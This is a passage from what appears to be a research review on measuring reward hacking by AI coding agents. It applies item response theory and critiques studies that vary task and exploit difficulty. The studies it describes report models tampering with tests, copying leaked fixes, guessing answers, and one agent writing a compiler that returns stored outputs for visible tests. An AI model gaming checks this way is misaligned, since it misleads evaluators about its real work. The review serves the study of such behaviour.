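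So q1 is unlikely to be a single number for each model. The same model could copy published fixes whenever it can but tamper with tests only when its honest attempts fail. The ceiling effect would then be weak for copying and strong for tampering. Experiments discussed later vary the difficulty of the honest task and give a better idea of how common each pattern is.

### How hard the shortcut is

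Exploit difficulty is how hard it is to find a shortcut and make it work, as opposed to how hard it is to do the task honestly. It affects both q0 and q1, since a model can't use a shortcut it never finds.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied only the difficulty of the exploit, hiding the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the instructions included the answer's location. At the highest, the answer was encrypted and buried among decoy files. Models hacked less as the answer became harder to reach. Two of the five models hacked in every run at the lowest level and in none at any other level, so an evaluator who tested them only at the second level would have seen no hacking.

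The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a similar result after restricting file access and tightening its checks. The hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Hacking fell because the shortcuts had become harder to use or had disappeared, not because the models had become more honest or the difficulty of the tasks had noticeably changed.

Harder tasks are often harder to hack. A leaked answer is an exception, because it is equally easy to copy whether the task is easy or hard. But in the problems with one wrong test, a model that special-cases that test still has to pass all the others, which is harder when the problem is harder. Khalifa and colleagues suspected a similar effect on LeetCode.

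In *SpecBench* (2026), the reward hacking gap, the paper's measure of how severe hacking is, grew with the size of the program the agent had to write. The paper attributes this more to the growing number of ways the parts have to work together than to the difficulty of each part. Longer tasks may therefore make honest success less likely and give the agent more opportunities to hack.

| | Easy to exploit | Hard to exploit |
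|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do honestly** | The rate is close to q1. A low rate shows that the model leaves an easy shortcut alone when it doesn't need it. | Almost any model will have a low rate. |
| **Hard to do honestly** | The rate is close to q0. A low rate is good evidence of restraint. | A low rate may reflect restraint or a lack of skill. A high rate shows that the model will go to some trouble to cheat. |

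An easy task with a hard exploit provides the least information because all three accounts predict few successful hacks. A model that hacks only as a last resort has no need to, and one that takes the easier route will do the task honestly. A model that cheats out of habit will try the exploit but rarely succeed, so only a count of its failed attempts could reveal the habit.

Many coding benchmarks are moving toward this corner of the table. Models are getting better at solving the tasks honestly, and evaluators are closing leaks, which makes exploits harder. Closing leaks is still worth doing because it makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes a hacking rate near zero less informative.

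## Item response theory and the information in each task

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models used in psychological and educational testing. It puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items (single questions or tasks) on the same scale. Test makers use it to calculate how much each item contributes to a measurement of ability. The same kind of calculation works for measuring hacking, but different tasks contribute the most.

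### Ability and difficulty on one scale

An IRT analysis starts from a table with a row for each test taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists such a table for SWE-bench Verified with 134 agents and 500 tasks. An ordinary benchmark score is the average of a row, so every item counts equally.

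The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model. It gives each test taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The probability of a pass is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 95% when it is three units above, and it falls to 5% when ability is three units below.

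The graph of P against ability, called the item curve, is S-shaped. It is nearly flat for test takers much too weak for the item, steep where ability is close to b, and nearly flat again for those much too strong. Ceiling effects come from the upper flat part, where a model that improves from three units above an item's difficulty to four raises its pass rate only from 95% to 98%.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, which sets how steep the curve is:

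P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, a test taker whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the same test taker passes only 62% of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

On a multiple-choice test, even someone who knows nothing gets some answers right. The three-parameter model (3PL) therefore adds a guessing parameter, c, below which the pass rate never falls:

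P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25, and a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty b then passes 62.5% of the time. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope of the curve at b as a(1 − c)/4, where a is the item's discrimination, so guessing at this rate makes the item a quarter less sensitive to ability there. Random code almost never passes a hidden test suite, so c matters little in honest coding runs, but hacking can have the same effect as guessing.

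### How much one result reveals about ability

Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the information about an unknown quantity is

(change in p per unit of the unknown)² / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is large when the outcome depends strongly on the unknown, and the denominator is the random variation in the outcome. Information adds up over independent observations, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

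In the 2PL model, the pass probability changes by aP(1 − P) per unit of ability, so the formula becomes

information about ability = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is greatest when P, the probability of passing it, is one half, which happens when ability equals difficulty. With discrimination a = 1, an item that the test taker passes half of the time provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.0475 at a pass rate of 95% and about 0.01 at 99%. One well-matched item therefore provides about as much information as five items with a 95% pass rate or 25 with a 99% pass rate. The standard error of the ability estimate would be 0.2 with a hundred well-matched items and 1.0 with a hundred items at a 99% pass rate.

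Which items are most informative depends heavily on the test-taker's ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ranked the arithmetic problems in the MGSM benchmark by their information and selected the top half, once for a model slightly (one unit) below median ability and once for a model slightly above it. The two halves shared about 38% of their items, compared with the 50% expected if both were picked at random.

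### How researchers use IRT on language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to build an adaptive test. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. They then gave each new model the item that was most informative at the model's estimated ability, updated the estimate and repeated.

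One test of the method used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random items scored by plain accuracy, the predictions were off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with IRT reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the gain was less than one place, so the choice of items matters most when there are few of them.

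IRT also works on behavior other than answering correctly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass. On several of these benchmarks, around ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. For coding agents, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 1PL model to four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness, which made it possible to predict results for untested pairings of the two.

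IRT can do little to separate models that are already at a test's ceiling, though it may appear to. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one safety benchmark, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this range as extra resolution, but the logistic scale stretches small differences near 100%. If all items had the same difficulty and a discrimination (a) of 1, a model scoring 95.7% would be 3.1 units above that difficulty, and one scoring 99.9% would be 6.9 units above it. At 99.9%, even 1,000 items would leave a standard error of about one unit in the ability estimate.

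Estimates for single items are even less reliable, because IRT was designed for exams with thousands of test takers and AI researchers usually have dozens or a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and analyzed each separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

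An item's difficulty can't be estimated when every model passes it or every model fails it. If every model passes, the item is easy, but the results don't reveal how easy, and the estimate drifts toward minus infinity. Hofmann and colleagues warn of the same problem at the other extreme, where all the items that no model has solved get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model released later will quickly start solving these items, but the old estimates don't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones.

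Running the same models more often doesn't make up for having too few models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations in which the uncertainty of item estimates shrank with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving it takes four times as many models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 18,000 conditions, which found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed.

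Models with similar overall ability scores can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. A task's average difficulty is therefore only a rough guide to whether a particular model will get stuck on it.

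### How much one run reveals about hacking

For a hacking evaluation, the unknown is q0, the probability that a model hacks when it is stuck. Suppose that q1 is zero, and that the evaluator knows the honest solve rate, s, and records only whether each run contains a hack. The probability of a hack is then q0(1 − s), which changes by 1 − s per unit of q0. Putting this into the general formula and canceling a factor of 1 − s gives

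information about q0 = (1 − s) / (q0(1 − (1 − s)q0))

When q0 is 0.3, one run provides about 0.17 units of information if s is 0.95 and about 1.96 if s is 0.5. One run on the harder task therefore provides about as much information as twelve on the easier one, mostly because the model gets stuck ten times as often. For other values of q0, this ratio is between 10 and 19.

| Honest solve rate (s) | Information about ability (a = 1) | Information about q0 (q0 = 0.3) | Runs for a standard error of 5 points in q0 |
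|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | about 12,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | about 2,400 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.71 | about 560 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.96 | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 3.51 | about 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.76 | 84 |

(The two information columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Easy tasks provide little information about either a model's ability or q0. A hard task that the model always fails provides no information about its ability, because the result is known in advance, but it is the best kind of task for measuring q0, because every run shows what the model does when honest work fails.

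A hacking evaluation built from the tasks that best measure ability would therefore be much better than an easy benchmark, but it would collect less than half as much information per run as one built from tasks that no model can do. The usual way of preparing data for IRT can even remove the tasks that are most informative about hacking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, removed every item on which all models got the same result, which is sensible when the goal is to compare models on that item. In a coding benchmark, the same rule would remove every task that no model can do.

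An evaluator shouldn't simply pick the tasks with the lowest pass rates, because some of them will be broken, like the many flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. IRT may help find these. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for items that stronger models were more likely to get wrong, a sign that the answer key is at fault. Of the 200 items it flagged most strongly, 95% had wrong or debatable answers. Those were preference and multiple-choice questions, however, and the method may work less well on coding tasks that every model fails.

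The formula also assumes that q0 is the same on every task. If shortcuts are harder to use on the hard tasks, a run on those tasks gives plenty of information about q0 there, but not about q0 on tasks with easy shortcuts.

Finally, information adds up across runs only if the runs are independent given ability and difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can violate this assumption even if it remembers nothing from one item to the next. In coding, fifty tasks from one project may all contain the same leak, so a model may hack all fifty or none, depending on whether it knows how to use the leak. Those fifty runs provide far less information than fifty independent ones.

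### Why other tendencies call for easy tasks

Some researchers who measure tendencies deliberately choose easy tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) adapts IRT to traits such as risk aversion, where too much or too little can lead to a bad answer. It replaces the S-shaped curve with a hill-shaped one, so that a model does best when its tendency is within a certain range. It also uses simple multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's tendency and not a lack of ability.

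This is a good design for measuring risk aversion, because any choice between a safe option and a gamble, however simple, can reveal a model's caution. But a model that hacks only as a last resort has no reason to hack on an easy task. Easy tasks are still the right choice for measuring q1.

### A model with three outcomes

Standard IRT models for coding benchmarks have only two outcomes, a pass and a failure, so an evaluator has to count each hack as one or the other. Counting hacks as passes credits the model with ability it may not have. Counting them as failures is also wrong if the model could have done the task honestly, as o3 could in the log-file example. It is more natural to give hacks an outcome of their own:

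| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Honest pass | s(1 − q1) |
| Honest fail | (1 − s)(1 − q0) |
| Hack | s·q1 + (1 − s)q0 |

Here a hack counts whether or not it earns a pass. This could become an IRT model if s followed the 2PL curve, with the model's ability and the task's difficulty, b. Two more curves of the same shape could give q0 and q1, with the model's readiness to hack in place of ability and the exploit difficulty in place of b. Each model would then have separate scores for how capable it is and how readily it cheats.

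An older model, which Takayama and Shimizu trace to Bock (1972), handles results that fall into unordered categories. It gives each category its own parameters, so different wrong answers can provide different information about ability. An evaluator could use it for the three outcomes here, but its basic form gives each test taker only one score, which would again mix ability with readiness to hack.

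Recording whether each run ends in a hack, an honest failure or an honest pass gives more information about q0. If q1 is zero, hacks and honest failures come only from runs in which the model was stuck, and honest passes come only from runs in which it wasn't. The evaluator then no longer has to know s in advance, and the information per run rises to (1 − s)/(q0(1 − q0)). With q0 at 0.3, it rises from 0.17 to 0.24 on the easier task and from 1.96 to 2.38 on the harder one.

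If q1 may be above zero, the three outcomes alone aren't enough. Suppose that 100 runs of one task produce 76 honest passes, 14 honest failures and 10 hacks. At least three quite different models would be expected to produce these counts:

| Honest solve rate (s) | q0 | q1 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 42% | 0% | Hacks only when stuck |
| 80% | 30% | 5% | Hacks mostly when stuck |
| 86% | 0% | 12% | Hacks only when it has no need to |

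More runs of the same kind can't settle which row is right, because there are three unknowns and the shares of the outcomes give only two independent numbers. Sealed runs can settle it by measuring s separately. If the model passes 80% of sealed runs, the middle row is right, provided that closing the shortcuts doesn't also make honest work harder.

Even with sealed runs, fitting the full model would take a lot of data because it has more parameters than the 2PL, whose estimates are already unstable. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that standard IRT assumes an item's difficulty is fixed, while in an interactive task it can depend on what the agent did earlier. For instance, an agent that breaks the project's code in its first few steps makes the rest of the task harder.

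### Hacked passes make tasks look easier

Researchers usually estimate a task's difficulty from how many models pass it, so hacked passes lower the estimate. Suppose a model honestly passes a task in 30% of runs and hacks half of the remaining runs, always successfully. Its recorded pass rate is 65%, and the task appears about 1.5 units easier on the 1PL scale than it is.

This is the three-parameter model with q0 in place of the guessing parameter c. A model that can't solve a task passes by hacking with probability q0, much as a test taker who doesn't know the answer passes by guessing with probability c. Tasks that even weak models pass surprisingly often may therefore be hackable, but pass rates alone can't confirm this, because a lenient test would produce the same pattern. Looking for such tasks could also miss hacks that weak models lack the skill to carry out.

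The distortion matters most when someone wants to know whether models hack more on difficult tasks. If they sort tasks by recorded pass rate, the tasks with the most successful hacks move toward the easy end. A real increase in hacking with difficulty could then look flat or even reversed. (Memorized solutions also lower the apparent difficulty of a task, without any hacking during the run.)

More elaborate methods can have the same problem. Ge and colleagues first estimated difficulties from recorded passes, then trained a second model to predict them from the task description, the correct fix, the tests and the project's code. Benchmark designers can use such predictions to estimate how hard a new task will be for agents. But if the recorded passes include hacks, the predictions will partly reflect how easy a task is to exploit, especially since the tests are among the inputs.

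Several measures of difficulty don't depend on which models passed. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) computes features of the correct fix and the surrounding project, such as how widely the changes are scattered across files. But fitting the weights of these features to recorded passes makes the measure circular again, because it then depends on which models passed. Human effort is another option. Ge and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that IRT difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task.

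### Rajan's audit

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, faced this problem when studying whether weak tests inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered 49 of the 500 tasks. For each, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote several patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass the tests, using the results of failed attempts to improve later ones. At least one such patch passed on 14 tasks, which Rajan labeled hackable. The other 35 counted as robust.

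Rajan then compared pass rates on the two groups of tasks for 134 model submissions to the benchmark. The average submission's pass rate was 25.64 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks. Some of that gap could be because those tasks were easier to solve honestly, so the comparison needed a control for difficulty.

The audit measured task difficulty using ratings that software developers gave before any model attempted the tasks. Rajan rejected using the share of models that solved each task because, if exploitable tests raise pass rates, the exploitable tasks will look easy, and adjusting for that will remove part of the effect under study. Among tasks with similar ratings, pass rates were 14.14 points higher on the exploitable ones (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

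The choice of control was right, but the confidence interval is much too narrow for conclusions about exploitable tasks in general. It reflects variation between submissions, all of which faced the same 14 exploitable and 35 robust tasks. If those 14 tasks happened to be easier in some way that the ratings missed, nearly every submission would show a positive difference, and adding submissions would not help. As a rough estimate, if pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of tasks alone would add a standard error of about 9.5 points, and the interval would run from about −4 to 33. The sample also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

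A task can have exploitable tests without any model having hacked it. Claude Sonnet 4 was trying to write wrong patches that pass, while the 134 submissions came from agents that were supposed to fix the bugs. An agent can make an honest attempt, miss part of the problem and still pass because the tests are lenient. The comparison counted passes without checking whether the patches were correct, so it doesn't establish Rajan's interpretation that models produce wrong but passing patches more often on the exploitable tasks, though that may well be true. Checking the patches would show how many were wrong, and the transcripts of those runs could help separate honest mistakes from attempts to exploit the tests.

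## Experiments that made the honest task harder

If models hack mainly because honest work is hard or slow, their hacking rates should rise when a researcher makes the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. Two studies have tried this, and several others compare easy tasks with hard ones with less control over other differences. Most found more hacking on the harder tasks. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from difficulty, because harder tasks also tend to be longer and often have different shortcuts.

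### Twice as many steps

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program and reassembling records from scattered files. Each family has six steps, and each step has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. According to the paper, both variants have the same shortcuts. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones.

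Hacking rates rose in all 13 models. These are seven of them:

| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected on hard if only run length mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

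The last column roughly estimates the effect of longer runs. A run with nearly twice as many tool calls gives the model nearly twice as many opportunities to hack. If the chance of hacking at each call stayed the same, o3's rate would rise from 11.8% to 21.4%, slightly more than it actually did. For all seven models that hacked more than 3% of the standard variants, the rate on the hard variants is within three percentage points of the estimate. Longer runs alone could therefore explain their increase. Run length explains much less of the increase in the other six models, whose rates started near zero.

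Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0.0% to 1.8% is weak evidence by itself, as the paper acknowledges. The paper counts each separately scored step as one observation, and each chain of steps that a model has to complete in order as another. That gives 275 observations per model (240 steps and 35 chains), which matches the published confidence intervals. If the hard variants had the same number of observations, 1.8% would be five hacks, and the difference between five and zero has a p-value of about 0.06. There are also only 24 different steps, so all five hacks could come from one step with an unusually tempting shortcut.

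No model's hacking rate fell, which is more convincing because chance would rarely produce that result across 13 models. But all 13 faced the same hard variants, so the result shows that these particular variants attract more hacking, and difficulty may not be the only reason. The hard variants also contain more decoys, which the benchmark's rules for locking down the environment list alongside cached answers as material that agents might exploit. The shortcuts may therefore have become more numerous or easier to notice.

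Some published rates are also odd. DeepSeek-V3's rate on the data-pipeline family is 0.4%, but a single hack in that family's 60 steps would be 1.7%. The paper may have weighted its results, in which case the confidence intervals are only approximate because they assume simple counts.

Hacking rose moderately in chains of up to four steps, jumped at five and then leveled off. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the model cannot see, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. Uncertainty about success may therefore contribute to hacking, along with the amount of work. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single hacked chain changes its rate by 20 percentage points.

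The ceiling effect does not explain the differences in hacking between models on this benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 86.2% of the standard variants and o3 on 87.9%, so they had about the same opportunity to hack, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. If the runs Sonnet 4.5 failed are the ones where it was stuck, it was stuck about 38 times without hacking, which puts its q0 (the hacking rate when honest work fails) below about 9%. Either o3's q0 is at least about 50%, or o3 also hacked tasks it could have done honestly.

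### Fewer guesses and more disks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers better control over the shortcuts, because the researchers planted them. They gave each of three games a hidden file containing the answer and a bug in the game's code that a player could exploit. Looking through the files did not use up a turn. The researchers then set five levels of difficulty for each game:

- In Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two.
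- In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, they raised the number of disks from three to seven.
- In the 15-puzzle, which has sliding tiles, they raised the number of random moves used to scramble the board from 5 to 50.

Five models each played ten games at each level, 750 games in all. In most combinations of model and game, hacking became more common as the game became harder. But ten games are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Three hacks in ten games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the overall trend is more reliable than any one model's curve.

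The games also become harder in different ways. With two guesses at Wordle, even a good player mostly needs luck. Tower of Hanoi has a well-known method that works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution grows from 7 moves with three disks to 127 with seven. A model that hacks the seven-disk game may still know how to solve it.

Models sometimes hack before they have failed. In one published trace of two-guess Wordle, the model read the game's code, noted that it had only two attempts, and looked for the answer before making a guess. This still fits the idea that models hack when they cannot win honestly, if expecting to fail is enough to trigger the hacking.

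The instructions did not forbid looking at other files, and the paper acknowledges that a model may open one out of curiosity. If harder games lead models to explore more, some of the increase in hacking could be accidental. But according to the paper, the models' written reasoning often shows them recognizing the exploit and deciding to use it. This evidence is fairly convincing for the planted bug, which a model has to use on purpose, but less convincing for the answer file, because just opening it counts as a hack.

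Hacking fell when the same researchers kept Wordle's difficulty fixed and hid the answer more deeply. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small model on math problems with leaked answers, given either directly or as a calculation the model first had to work out. The model learned to exploit the direct leak within a few training steps, and took longer with each extra stage in the calculation. Making the honest task harder and making the shortcut harder therefore seem to have opposite effects on hacking, which confounds any comparison that changes both at once.

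### Searches for the fix in repository tasks

Gui compared 20 existing tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, without making any of them harder, and found that more models searched on the harder tasks. For example, seven of the eight models searched on a task about debugging data in a compiler, but only two did on a task to make a file path configurable. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

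These judgments of difficulty rest on an unusual measure, the standard deviation of a task's reward over repeated attempts. Gui treats a higher value as a sign of a harder task. But if a model passes a task with probability s, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is s(1 − s), which is greatest at a pass rate of 50% and is the same at 10% as at 90%. A task that no model can do would have no variance, so this measure would rate it about as easy as the email correction.

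Gui acknowledges that low variance means a task is always solved or always failed. Variance still works as a measure of difficulty if the models pass each of the 20 tasks at least half of the time, because more variance then means a lower pass rate. The descriptions of the two tasks without searches suggest that low variance does mean an easy task here. But Gui doesn't report pass rates. The rewards also cannot be simple zeros and ones, because some of the standard deviations are around 1, and the standard deviation of a long series of zeros and ones cannot exceed about 0.5. Pass rates from sealed runs would be a much better measure of difficulty.

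Run length is also a problem here, because each command is another chance to do something that Gui counts as hacking. A model can correct an email address in a few commands, but fixing a race condition in the Linux kernel may take dozens. The models also worked in a read-only mode, so they could not run tests to check their fixes. In one run, a model remembered the upstream code for a video decoder but still tried to download the current version, possibly to check its memory, since it could not do so by running the code.

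Gui separately tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found almost no hacking. The only flagged action was a query about installed packages, on a task that normally involves such queries. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem described in earlier reports. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs. The two tests used different prompts, permissions and network access, so both rates probably depend on the setup as well as the model.

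### Less hacking on a harder benchmark

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, found the opposite pattern in two of three models. They ran the models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks and lower pass rates. A panel of three AI judges read each run and decided whether the model had tried to get the solution from the web, the project's history, its memory or elsewhere.

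| Model | Attempts, SWE-bench Multilingual | Attempts, DeepSWE | Successful shortcuts, SWE-bench Multilingual | Successful shortcuts, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 89.1% | 43.8% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 55.5% | 71.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 74.6% | 79.2% | 7.4% |

(These runs had network access and ordinary instructions.)

The available shortcuts changed along with the difficulty. DeepSWE's designers describe its tasks as original, so many probably have no published fix to find. This would explain why successful shortcuts became much rarer in all three models, even in DeepSeek's, which tried more often. An evaluator who counted only successes would conclude that difficulty reduces hacking, as Khalifa and colleagues' LeetCode results also seemed to suggest.

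The rates on the easier benchmark challenge the ceiling argument more seriously. With an added instruction to work out the solution independently, Qwen's model passed 76.9% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. Under ordinary instructions, it attempted a shortcut in 90.1% of runs. If 76.9% is roughly its honest solve rate, then at most 23.1% of runs were shortcut attempts on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, and at least 67% were attempts on tasks it could. Its q1 (the hacking rate when honest work would succeed) is therefore at least 87%. The same calculation gives at least 80% for GLM and at least 46% for DeepSeek.

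An attempt here can be fairly mild. The judges count using a remembered fix as one, though Gui treats it as honest. A stricter definition of hacking would lower these figures. But the judges agreed with human reviewers on 95% of attempts by Qwen's model in this setting, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a q1 this large. An easy benchmark would reveal this behavior as long as the evaluators looked for attempts.

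### Weak models that rarely hack

Comparing models is another way to study difficulty, since the same task is harder for a weaker model. If being stuck were enough to cause hacking, the weakest models would hack the most.

When about 80 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted 250 hard Python puzzles ten times each, no model combined a low honest solve rate with a high hacking rate. Many fairly capable models also barely hacked, and some 10 to 15 models accounted for nearly all the hacking. The weakest models may have been unable to cheat even when they were stuck, because passing a puzzle dishonestly means tricking the program that checks the answer, which takes some skill.

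The main difference between models that hacked and models that did not was training to reason at length before answering, rather than capability. In every family that had both reasoning and ordinary versions, the reasoning version hacked 2 to 23 times as often. For instance, the ordinary version of Phi-4 hacked 5 of its 2,500 attempts, while a reasoning version hacked 102. Longer reasoning may help a model find exploits, and training may also have rewarded it for using them, but the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

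Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found the reverse pattern on science and math problems. They counted a solution as hacked if the model guessed or searched for the answer when the problem called for a derivation. The rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. They included weaker models only in the two harder groups, which exaggerates the increase, but the rate for the strongest current models still rose from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

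Here the weaker models hacked more when stuck. GPT-4.1 hacked 64% of the problems it did not solve properly, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming that every hack came from a run in which the model was stuck. Guessing a number takes little skill, so even weak models can do it when they cannot solve a problem properly. Tricking a checking program takes more skill, which probably explains much of the difference from the Python puzzles.

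PHYBench is among the hardest benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, yet it had the lowest hacking rate of them, at 16%. They suggest that its answers, which are formulas, are harder to guess than whole numbers. Their measurements are rough, because the AI judges missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Those errors could obscure differences between benchmarks but are unlikely to produce a rise from 2% to 37%.

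### Longer programs

*SpecBench* has 30 programming tasks that vary widely in length, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. It measures the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. The hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. The paper does not report a hacking rate by task length.

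The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 among those over 25,000. In the paper's fitted line, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size is a weak predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Most of the gap isn't hacking in the sense used here. The paper's review of the programs found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had developed it against SpecBench's visible tests. The gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which is an ordinary defect. The gap may therefore grow only because larger programs are harder to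 get right.

One of the rare exploits shows how difficulty can produce a hacked result. An agent asked to write a C compiler first produced an honest 7,900-line version that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line program that recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored outputs. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the software running the agent kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

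If the honest compiler had passed every visible test, the fake one could not have scored higher. An evaluator who keeps only the best of many attempts can therefore find more hacking on hard tasks, even if the model cheats equally often on all tasks. On easy tasks, honest attempts score as well as hacked ones, so the evaluator keeps fewer of the hacked ones.

### How the results fit the three accounts

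The idea that models hack as a last resort fits Gui's transcripts best, because searches usually followed a stalled attempt. It also fits the results when Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of properly derived correct answers also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models had mostly been guessing on problems for which they had no honest solution. The two-guess Wordle result fits too, if an expected failure counts as well as an actual one.

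The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the idea that models take whichever route takes less work. Closing the shortcuts hardly changed the success rate, so nearly all the hacks this prevented must have been either unnecessary or unsuccessful. The models could do most of the work, and they hacked more when there was more of it. The Tower of Hanoi results also support this idea, since extra disks add moves to a method that the models probably know. Wang and colleagues' observation that models learned harder exploits more slowly supports it too.

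The high attempt rates that Ludwig and colleagues found could reflect either easy shortcuts or habit. Blocking the network barely changed how often the models tried, which suggests habit, although a model has to try the network to learn that it is blocked. The instruction to work independently cut attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual to between 9% and 14%, so if this is a habit, a short instruction can largely suppress it.

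The Python puzzle results don't clearly favor any of the three accounts, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the last-resort account, in which every stuck model is equally likely to hack. SpecBench cannot distinguish between the accounts because it mostly measures unfinished work.

Easier shortcuts explain the widest range of these results, including the drop in hacking when exploits become harder. But none of the studies reports how often each model passes each task with the shortcuts closed, which is needed to measure q0 and q1 separately. On a task that honest work cannot pass, s is known to be zero, so the hacking rate is q0.

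## Tasks designed so that honest work cannot reach the top score

The surest way to reduce the honest solve rate to zero is to make the tests wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this to tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench.

### ImpossibleBench

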